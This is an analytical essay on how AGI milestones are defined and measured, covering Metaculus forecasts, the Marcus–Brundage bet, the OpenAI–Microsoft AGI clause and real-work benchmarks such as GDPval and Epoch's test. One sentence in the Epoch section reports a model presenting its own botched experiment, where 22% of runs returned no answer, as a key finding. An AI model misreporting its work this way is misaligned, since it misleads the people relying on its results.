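- **Expert knowledge:** score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on a question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, now known as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- **Programming:** solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with its first answer to each.

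Here, the human baseline is that "at least some humans" can do each of the four tasks, though not necessarily the same humans for each. Few people could score 75% in every subject on MMLU.

Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of specialized programs cobbled together for the purpose, which would be enough for HLMI. It is not meant as a test of self-knowledge.

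A developer can settle either question by demonstrating such a system, or by stating confidently and credibly that an existing one meets the criteria. If people dispute the result of the weakly general question, its author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. For the general question, a vote by a similar committee is enough without a demonstration. Three people would then settle a forecast to which about 1,900 have contributed. In the LEAP survey, the whole panel decides the outcome.

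### How the dates have moved

According to The Decoder, the community at one point expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date it had forecast in early 2020. The table gives the median forecast for each month since the start of 2025 for which a copy exists.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | |
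| September 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In June 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was February 7, 2027. A year later, it was June 23, 2028, a delay of more than sixteen months, although AI had improved quickly in the meantime. The median forecast put weakly general AI about 20 months away at the start of that year and 24 months away at the end.

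This makes more sense if many of the forecasters thought AI could already meet most of the criteria and were waiting for somebody to prove it than if they were mainly predicting how capable AI would become. Each month without a demonstration would then be a reason to expect a longer wait.

The dates moved earlier again in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus showed medians of September 3, 2027 for the weakly general question and November 8, 2030 for the general one. Both questions were still open. The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029, so forecasters disagreed widely about when AI would complete even a list of four specific tasks.

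### Three items met and an Atari game left

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, went through the weakly general list and found only one item that AI had not clearly achieved. That item was the old Atari game, according to gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI*. Blockchain News reports that the models he credited included GPT-3, from 2020.

A strict judge could fail an AI system on the mathematics item even if it can obviously do school mathematics. The early wording requires a system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than that, and outsiders can't check. Without this limit, the item would look trivial, because AI systems have got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Winograd item is simpler because it has a numerical threshold and no such limit on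 training.

Whether AI has passed the Turing test is more debatable. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four items because it is the only one in which judges can look for a system's weaknesses. The organizers no longer run the prize, so nobody can now win it. In September 2026, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed earlier GPT models, rather than OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, as the evidence on Turing's imitation game.

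The criteria require one system to do every task on the list. If GPT-3 did one task and later models did the others, the criteria have not been met, even though every task has been done. A newer model can presumably do what its predecessors could, but someone still has to demonstrate it.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error. The player has to explore, remember and plan through long stretches without any reward, so a program that tries random moves gets almost no feedback on what works. The 100-hour limit also excludes programs that need the equivalent of years of play to learn the game. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the question settled in spirit since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and of Agent57, a game-playing system. It considers the question still open in practice because one unified system has to learn this game within the limit.

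The Montezuma's Revenge requirement may be easier to meet than it seems. In August 2025, the 61 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) expected AI to learn the game in less than 30 minutes by February 2026. A month later, the median forecast for weakly general AI was April 2027. The two groups of forecasters were different, and playing the game is not necessarily the same as exploring all 24 rooms. But if the first group was roughly right about the game, the extra year must be due to the Turing test, the unified-system clause, or a lack of interest in running the experiment.

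Results from September 2026 also suggest that the game is within reach. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished Portal, a much more modern puzzle game, for $571 in computing costs. But success at one game doesn't guarantee success at another, and developers have little to gain from demonstrating a model on a 1984 game.

### What the forecast is a forecast of

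Critics of the Metaculus questions say that the forecasts are about the questions' own criteria, not general AI. Users who want a good score should indeed forecast when the criteria will be met as written, however odd the wording is. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions that prediction markets have a crude name for people who make a perceptive bet and lose it on a technicality. But some users may have read only the title, and nobody knows how many, so the median may combine forecasts of two different events.

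A better title helps somewhat. In an earlier version of the weakly general question, the term for a system that met the same four items was "an artificial general intelligence", which was far more misleading than the present name. But even the harder list may be too easy for its title. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the system that settles the general question AGI. That is weak evidence, because the market had only seven traders and depends on one person's opinion.

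Replacing the list with expert opinion would remove the technicalities but make the result harder to predict. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required agreement among "industry experts". One trader considered industry experts biased and refused to bet without a definition. Another bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system clause, which were part of the market's rule only through a link. Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, guesses that fewer than 5% of questions on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, end in a dispute, but finds AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus much worse.

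#### One item can delay everything

A system must meet all four criteria, so one badly chosen item can delay the result for years after AI has met the others. The delay also distorts questions that measure time from the weak AGI date. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus users expected 28.1 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. If the Atari game delays the weak AGI date by a year, that interval should shrink by a year even though superintelligence is no closer.

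There is a reasonable case for including the Atari game, because it is the only item that tests whether a system can learn from experience in an unfamiliar setting, as a general system should. Without it, a system that only answers questions and chats could satisfy the whole list. But a single game is a poor sample of that ability, and a person who can't finish Montezuma's Revenge can still be generally intelligent.

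The model car may have a similar role in the general question. It is the only item that needs a robot, so a system that could do all the expert work on a computer would still fail if it couldn't complete this item.

#### One network trained for four tests

The unified-system clause excludes a collection of separate programs, but not a single network trained specifically on the listed tasks. A developer could fine-tune a language model on Winograd schemas, SAT problems and the Atari game. That network would do all the tasks and could describe its progress as it worked, but it might be no better at anything else.

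Defenders of the questions reply that nobody seems to have prepared a system specifically for the listed tasks, although it is probably possible. That is somewhat reassuring for a question with no prize, but a list with money or prestige at stake would give developers more reason to try. The two Turing tests are harder to prepare for than the other items because a judge can ask about anything, which is a good argument for including one.

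#### Items go out of date

The Loebner Prize shows how quickly a criterion can lose its meaning. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), opened in September 2021 and lasted about a month, with its result recorded as "Ambiguous". The weakly general question is still usable because it refers to a test "of the type" that would win the medal, but somebody now has to decide which tests are of that type.

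Exam and benchmark questions spread online with their answers, so later models are more likely to have seen them in training. Requiring an exam from a fixed period, as with the SAT, keeps the difficulty constant but makes this problem worse each year.

Barnett eventually called the old criteria out of date and wrote a new question without a list. A single Turing test decides it, with three requirements:

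- **Long:** the AI communicates with the judges for at least two hours.
- **Informed:** the judges, and the people who compete with the AI to seem human, are all experts on current AI and how it fails.
- **Adversarial:** the judges try to expose the AI, and the people try to show that they are human.

Under Barnett's rule, the AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the people. If five people take part alongside the AI, at least half of the judges must rate it above just one of them. A judge who guessed at random would pick out the AI as the impostor one time in six, or about 17% of the time. The AI can still pass if half of the judges pick it out, which is three times the rate expected by chance, so the rule is more generous to the AI than the strict conditions suggest.

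In October 2025, the median date for this test on Metaculus was May 2029, more than four years before the median of October 2033 for Barnett's earlier question. The new test is at least as long as the old one and has better-informed judges, so the conversation requirement probably doesn't explain the earlier question's later date. The model car is the most likely reason, although only 175 people had forecast the new question, compared with about 1,800 for the old one.

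Barnett's revision removes the odd items and makes the test harder to train for. But it relies entirely on the assumption that any serious gap in a machine's abilities will show up in conversation. A two-hour conversation can't test whether a system could pick up the parts of a model car, only whether it knows how to build one.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on December 30, 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The two agreed that eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

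| Level, as the two describe it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
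| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify |

The table groups the tasks by their order in the bet. Marcus's earlier proposed tests included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the two bettors left out physical work so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

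They also addressed two difficulties that the Metaculus questions leave open. A task counts if it is technically feasible at modest cost, with a suggested limit of about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort. This applies even if nobody has tried the task because it would not be profitable, so an untested Atari game would not delay settling the bet. They also allow some tailoring to each task rather than requiring one unified system, but they do not allow ten completely separate systems. They thought some preparation was fair because people also have to learn how to write a screenplay.

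Judges acceptable to both sides will decide the bet. They may consult anyone, take months, and consider how general the successful systems are. This flexibility is useful for judging tasks such as writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, but it makes the bet harder to forecast than a benchmark score.

The two have already amended the terms. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, raised concerns about the proof task, so they limited it to proofs that rest on mathematics already in formal libraries, or within a short distance of it. Success means converting 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. This puts a strict rule inside a lenient one. A system that converts 95% of papers correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20, since

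0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

#### The odds and the current standing

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both also pledged to donate their own sums whatever happens, so each pays the same either way and the winner chooses where all $22,000 goes. This makes the ten-to-one odds mostly a public statement of confidence. Without these pledges, Brundage should accept the bet only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance in January 2025.

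The bet is still open, with about a year to go. The proof and discovery tasks look much closer to completion than they did when the two made the bet. OpenAI used Astra to formalize and verify a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that a stronger internal model had produced. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, announced three more discoveries, including an AI disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computing problems must take. These results are serious candidates, though the judges would have to decide whether they are "Nobel-caliber" and how much people had contributed.

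The evidence on video games is mixed. Portal is an old game with plenty of published solutions, so finishing it is weak evidence of skill at new games. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because its game-like environments are unfamiliar and come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, and AGI Society adds that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour attempt at Minecraft that failed, although Astra got further than any other AI system.

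Brundage could win without AI writing a great book or screenplay, but AI would then have to complete all eight remaining tasks, which are the six easier ones, the proofs and the discoveries. Several of the easier tasks require reliability, such as writing legal briefs with no invented cases and long programs with no bugs. The January 2025 estimate of a 17% chance that Brundage wins now seems too low, though Marcus still has several ways to win.

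Marcus pointed to these ten tasks in September 2026, after the head of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. But doing eight of them may be more than AGI requires, since no single person could do that many. A reader of the original post objected that hardly anyone can write Pulitzer-caliber books or make Nobel-caliber discoveries, and that a machine able to do so would be approaching superintelligence.

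### All of four or eight of ten

The Marcus–Brundage bet doesn't have to wait for the last task, only for the eighth, whichever that turns out to be. Suppose the tasks are independent and AI is equally likely to be able to do each of them:

| Chance of each task | All of four | At least eight of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% | 38% |
| 90% | 66% | 93% |

The rules are about equally hard to satisfy when AI has a 50% chance of passing each task, but the bet becomes much easier to satisfy as AI improves. The bet allows two failures, so one strange task can't block the result by itself.

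Real lists mix easy and hard tasks, which changes the probabilities a good deal. If AI has a 95% chance at each of the six easier tasks in the bet and a 30% chance at each of the four hardest, and the tasks are independent, it has about a 28% chance of doing at least eight and a 0.6% chance of doing all ten. Even if AI does all six easier tasks, the eight-of-ten rule requires it to do at least two of the four hardest, though any two count.

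A lenient pass rule can let a real gap go unnoticed. A system could pass the bet's eight-of-ten test and still be hopeless at writing books and screenplays, or at understanding films and novels. If the weakly general list had required three of its four items instead of all four, Mollick's count would have been enough to satisfy it by February 2026, except for the requirement that one system do everything. No system would have had to learn a game. Requiring every item makes sense when each is something any general system must be able to do. Few people would say that about Montezuma's Revenge, so requiring most items on a longer list would probably have been better.

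The number of events required can also be very low. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns an offer by Barnett and a colleague to bet at even odds that fewer than two of the AI events on a list would happen by January 1, 2026. The list included high scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, a very expensive training run, and a robot that could wash dishes. This rule suits a bet about whether AI is progressing quickly, since any two surprises would be informative, but it has little to do with whether a system is general.

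### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft had far more money at stake. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows their arrangement from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which would be difficult to apply in a dispute between two companies.

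The companies reportedly agreed on a financial test in 2023. According to documents The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Accountants can measure profit, but the reported test depended on the *ability* to generate $100 billion, which is a prediction about a business and could be disputed long before the profit was earned. Profit is also a poor measure of general capability, because a narrow product with no competitors might earn that much, and a very general system might earn little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply.

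The choice of judge was another problem. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature announcement. OpenAI would have had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft would have had one to deny it for as long as possible.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to use OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on the verdict and would last through 2032.

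A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still needs criteria to judge by. The companies did not define AGI in the announcement or say how they would choose the experts. In February 2026 they said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they did not publish the definition.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped tying payments to AGI. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and the announcement supports this, since the terms now depend on dates and a cap instead of a verdict on AGI. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026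 that he thought AGI had arrived, the remark apparently didn't change what either company owed the other.

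## Testing AI on samples of real work

Marcus and Brundage picked the ten tasks in their bet themselves, so a system that does eight of them may not be able to do much else. Random sampling can address this problem. A tester defines a population of work, such as everything American accountants did for clients last year, draws a few hundred tasks from it at random, and gives them to the machine. The share it passes estimates the share it would pass across the whole population, just as a poll of a thousand voters estimates opinion in a country. This method combines an aggregate measure with a list of tasks that people can check.

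### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a system passes all of 300 randomly drawn tasks. If it would fail a share *q* of the whole population, its chance of passing 300 in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup>. The largest failure share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

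If a system completes *n* sampled tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail less than about 3/*n* of the tasks in the population. That limit is about 1% for 300 tasks and 0.1% for 3,000.

A sample can't confirm a milestone of "every task", since the system may still fail tasks outside the sample. A threshold such as 90% is much easier to confirm. If a system passes about 280 of 300 sampled tasks, we can conclude with the same confidence that it can do more than 90% of the tasks in the population.

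What the estimate refers to depends on how the tester draws the tasks. If each distinct task has the same chance of selection, the result is a share of tasks, and if the chance is proportional to the time people spend on a task, it is a share of working hours. The estimate also covers only the population sampled. If that population makes up a share *e* of all the work someone cares about, and the system can do a share *p* of it, then the share *S* of all the work that it can do lies somewhere in the range

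*ep* ≤ *S* ≤ *ep* + (1 − *e*)

If the population includes half of the work and the pass rate is 90%, *S* could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Sampling more tasks makes the estimate of *p* more precise but gives no information about the half of the work outside the population.

None of these calculations hold for a hand-picked list, because test builders leave out tasks that are awkward to grade or too easy to be interesting, and no formula corrects for their choices. The main tests of AI on real work are all hand-picked to some degree.

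### GDPval: work judged by experts

To build OpenAI's *GDPval* test, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, after weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

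Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the finished document, spreadsheet or design that the professional produced. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the occupation grade the AI's work by comparing it with the professional's, without labels showing which is which.

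The first results came out in October 2025 and covered 220 of the tasks. Experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%. Companies have since released several generations of better models, which would presumably score much higher.

The 47.6% figure means that the model's work was nearly as good as an expert's on average, since two equally skilled experts would each match or beat the other at least half the time. It is not the share of tasks that the model could take over. Work that lost to an expert's could still be usable. When other experts rated deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so no more than about 18% of its work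 was unusable. It therefore succeeded on 39% of the tasks if its work had to match or beat an expert's, and on more than 80% if the work only had to be usable.

Some milestones, such as HLMI, also require machines to be cheaper than people. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, but somebody has to check the result. Suppose an expert tries the model once and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

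*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* is the time for the expert's review, *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is the time the expert would need alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109, and *M* works out at about 4.5. This gives

*T* ≈ 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

or a saving of about 11%. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the comparison leaves out the time a supervisor would often spend reviewing a person's work, so the model's real advantage was probably somewhat larger. It was still nowhere near 90-fold.

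The experts who wrote the tasks did not choose them at random. The test also leaves out physical work and tasks that depend on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive unwritten knowledge. The 220 graded tasks touch on 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks in the team's count, or about 14%.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose work by its share of GDP or from O\*NET, because many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This selection makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy for difficult work, but a GDPx score can't be used to estimate how much of the economy's work AI can do, which is what most aggregate milestones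 are about.

### Freelance projects and a research group's own work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole projects instead of single tasks. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some from elsewhere, for a total of 240 projects, including animated product videos, architectural plans, small games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the whole set was worth about $144,000. A project counts as automated if at least two of three evaluators think the AI's work fulfills the brief as well as the freelancer's did and that a reasonable client would accept it.

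The best agent in October 2025, Manus, automated about six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. If the projects were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate from 1% to 5%, so the small differences between agents may be due to chance. The six projects were also cheaper than average. Together they were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so weighting projects by price halves the score.

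The sample leaves out work that needs contact with a client or a team, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not show that AI can do such work. They also left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the test more useful for tracking progress, but it lowers the score. Suppose that a tenth of all freelance projects were writing that AI could do. The overall rate would then have been

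0.1 + 0.9 × 0.025 ≈ 12%

or nearly five times the published figure.

Epoch AI has tested models on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Graders used a rubric, a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements.

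In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

Hong and colleagues point out that the October average of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. A single bad mistake can also spoil the rest of the work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low an output limit, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

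Eleven tasks is a very small sample. Even if Epoch had drawn them at random, a model that failed all of them might still be able to do up to 24% of the group's work. The sample wasn't random, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. An earlier test, in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, used three tasks that a researcher had chosen partly because they would be hard for AI. If testers drop each task once AI masters it, the pass rate can stay at zero even as AI improves. The same can happen with a milestone tied to the work people are currently paid to do.

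### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | Standard | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Specified tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations | At least as good as an expert's deliverable | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Epoch AI's test | Tasks from its own work | Every requirement for an employee | No task (November 2026) |

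GPT-5's results on two of these tests, from the same period, are the best evidence on why the scores differ. It had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and automated 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The different standards for success probably explain little of this gap. Satisfying a reasonable client doesn't sound much harder than matching an expert with 14 years' experience. If GDPval is scored by the more lenient standard of usable work, GPT-5's result rises above 80%, which widens the gap. Both tests gave the model a complete brief, so missing information isn't the reason either. The freelance projects were longer, which must account for some of the gap, since win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer.

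The kind of work more likely explains most of the gap. According to Mazeika and colleagues, earlier tests consist mainly of programming, research and writing, while much of their own involves video, 3D models, sound and drawings. Agents in 2025 were poor at checking such work by looking or listening. Evaluators found that 36% of the deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly audio editing, image generation, reports and code for interactive charts.

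Epoch's test is also harder because nobody has specified in advance exactly what the model should do. Patwardhan and colleagues tried something similar with GDPval by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. In Epoch's test, models likewise did best at clearly defined coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to decide what was worth doing. Someone who pictures a task as already specified, as many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys probably did, will therefore expect AI to master it sooner than the job it belongs to.

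All three tests leave out physical work. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a definition of AGI that covers only what people do at a computer, and concedes that in most jobs this is "just one task among many".

### Expert ratings of occupational exams

For physical work, the OECD has asked experts what AI could do instead of testing AI directly. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* (Kalamova) describes a July 2022 study of 13 tasks from German and American certification exams for six occupations. Twelve computer scientists rated how confident they were that the technology of the time could do each task. The average ratings ranged from 10% to 92%. A majority thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, and there was no majority on the other four.

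These ratings are now out of date, especially for language. A few months before ChatGPT's release, the experts thought AI would find it moderately challenging to write concisely and suitably for the reader. They rated physical tasks lower, particularly those that involve handling a person's body, and the robotics specialists among them agreed.

Ratings are cheaper than tests but much less reliable. Two experts who rated the same 13 tasks at the same time gave average ratings of 30% and 73%. The experts also tended to give higher ratings to tasks with short descriptions. They were 35% confident that AI could do a manicure, which had a short description, and 19% confident about a chemical hair wave, which had a long one. The manicure may be easier, but a short description can also make a task look simpler than it is by leaving out the difficult steps.

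In a second study that September, the experts rated AI on the separate abilities that each task requires, and found the categories and scales confusing. The OECD has since developed this approach further. Its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* describes a measure of the gap between what AI can do and what an occupation needs, across nine cognitive, social and physical domains. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. AI may still be far from able to do a job with a small total gap, because the whole gap may lie in one essential ability, such as a waiter's ability to carry plates.

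### A nurse's shift

Nursing combines digital, physical and social work, so it shows how much a test can leave open. Imagine a hospital nurse who divides a 12-hour shift like this:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Records and written handover notes | 3 |
| Talking with patients and their families | 2 |
| Washing, lifting, injections and other physical care | 5 |
| Keeping watch, setting priorities and dealing with interruptions | 2 |

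A test like GDPval mainly covers the first row. One nurse who reviewed its healthcare tasks praised them for requiring clinical accuracy, professional formatting and close attention to the physician's words, all qualities of good paperwork. Suppose an AI system can do 95% of this nurse's paperwork, measured by time. Paperwork takes up a quarter of the shift, so the system can do between 24% and 99% of the nurse's work. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the nine hours that the test doesn't cover.

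In 2022, the OECD's experts thought that both the physical care and the conversations with patients would be very hard for AI. They would probably be more optimistic about the conversations today. A tester could add both rows to the population, using actors as patients and whatever robots are available, and the range would shrink to the two hours in the last row.

Those two hours are the hardest to write down as tasks. While filling in a chart, the nurse may notice that a patient who was chatty an hour ago now answers in single words, and go to check for an infection. Nobody assigned this check, and a task list for the shift would show only that the nurse was updating records.

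### Whether the missing parts can become tasks

Some people doubt that tests of separate tasks can measure a job. They argue that a job also includes noticing problems, switching between duties and answering for the result, which such tests leave out. On this view, a system could pass a test of every nursing task and still be a bad nurse.

The natural reply is to lengthen the list. For example, a tester can have the system update records while a simulated patient slowly deteriorates, and see whether it reacts. Testers can turn any shortcoming that a critic can describe into a test item in this way. Ho (2026), in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, proposes an equivalent of O\*NET for AI research alone, as a new way to track that field's automation.

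This reply is right about each missing part that someone names, but it doesn't show that the list will ever be complete. An observer could look for missing tasks by recording what nurses are doing at randomly chosen moments. This would catch duties that no job description mentions, but it would miss a nurse's watchfulness, because a nurse who is keeping watch appears to be filling in a chart.

Even a complete list wouldn't settle how well a system does the tasks together. Suppose that a system has a 1% failure rate, about the most that a perfect score on 300 tasks allows, and that a shift contains 30 tasks. If the failures are independent, it gets through a shift without any only 74% of the time:

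0.99<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.74

Human nurses make mistakes too, so mistakes alone don't disqualify the system. It matters whether the system notices and corrects its mistakes before they do harm, but a test that ends when the system hands in each piece of work can't measure that.

A task list can also make a job look harder to automate than it is. Nurses write handover notes because they go home at the end of a shift. A machine that worked around the clock might not need to write them, so failing at that task would hardly matter.

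The better answer to the critics is to sample longer pieces of work. A sample of whole nursing shifts includes handling interruptions, setting priorities and noticing problems that nobody was assigned to look for, without anyone having to list them. The calculation for 300 tasks also applies to 300 shifts. A system that completed all 300 to the standard of a competent nurse would very probably fail fewer than 1% of shifts like those sampled, though the result would not show how it would perform on a different kind of ward.

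The obstacle is the amount of expert time that grading takes. Each comparison on GDPval takes over an hour, and with nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, evaluating one model takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time expert work. Three hundred 12-hour shifts would take 3,600 hours just to watch once. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) try to make testing less expensive by having language models write exams for work tasks. This could cover far more occupations than human experts could, but a model that can't identify what makes a job difficult may leave that difficulty out of the exam.

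## Composite scores: turning many tests into one number

A composite score combines results from many tests into one number meant to show how capable an AI system is overall, whereas a sample of real work shows how much of one kind of work the system can do. If a particular score corresponded to human level, it would be a convenient milestone, because nobody would have to define tasks covering the whole economy. Only one of the three best-known composite scores includes a human level.

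### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They measure this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century using factor analysis, a method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. The AGI score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points.

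| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
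| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

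GPT-4 (2023) has an AGI score of 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) has 57%, or 58% in another version of the paper. Current models are several generations newer than GPT-5 and would presumably score higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks in the battery and give examples, but they don't fix the questions. They expect graders to use the best tests available at the time. This makes the score harder to game than one from an ordinary benchmark, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

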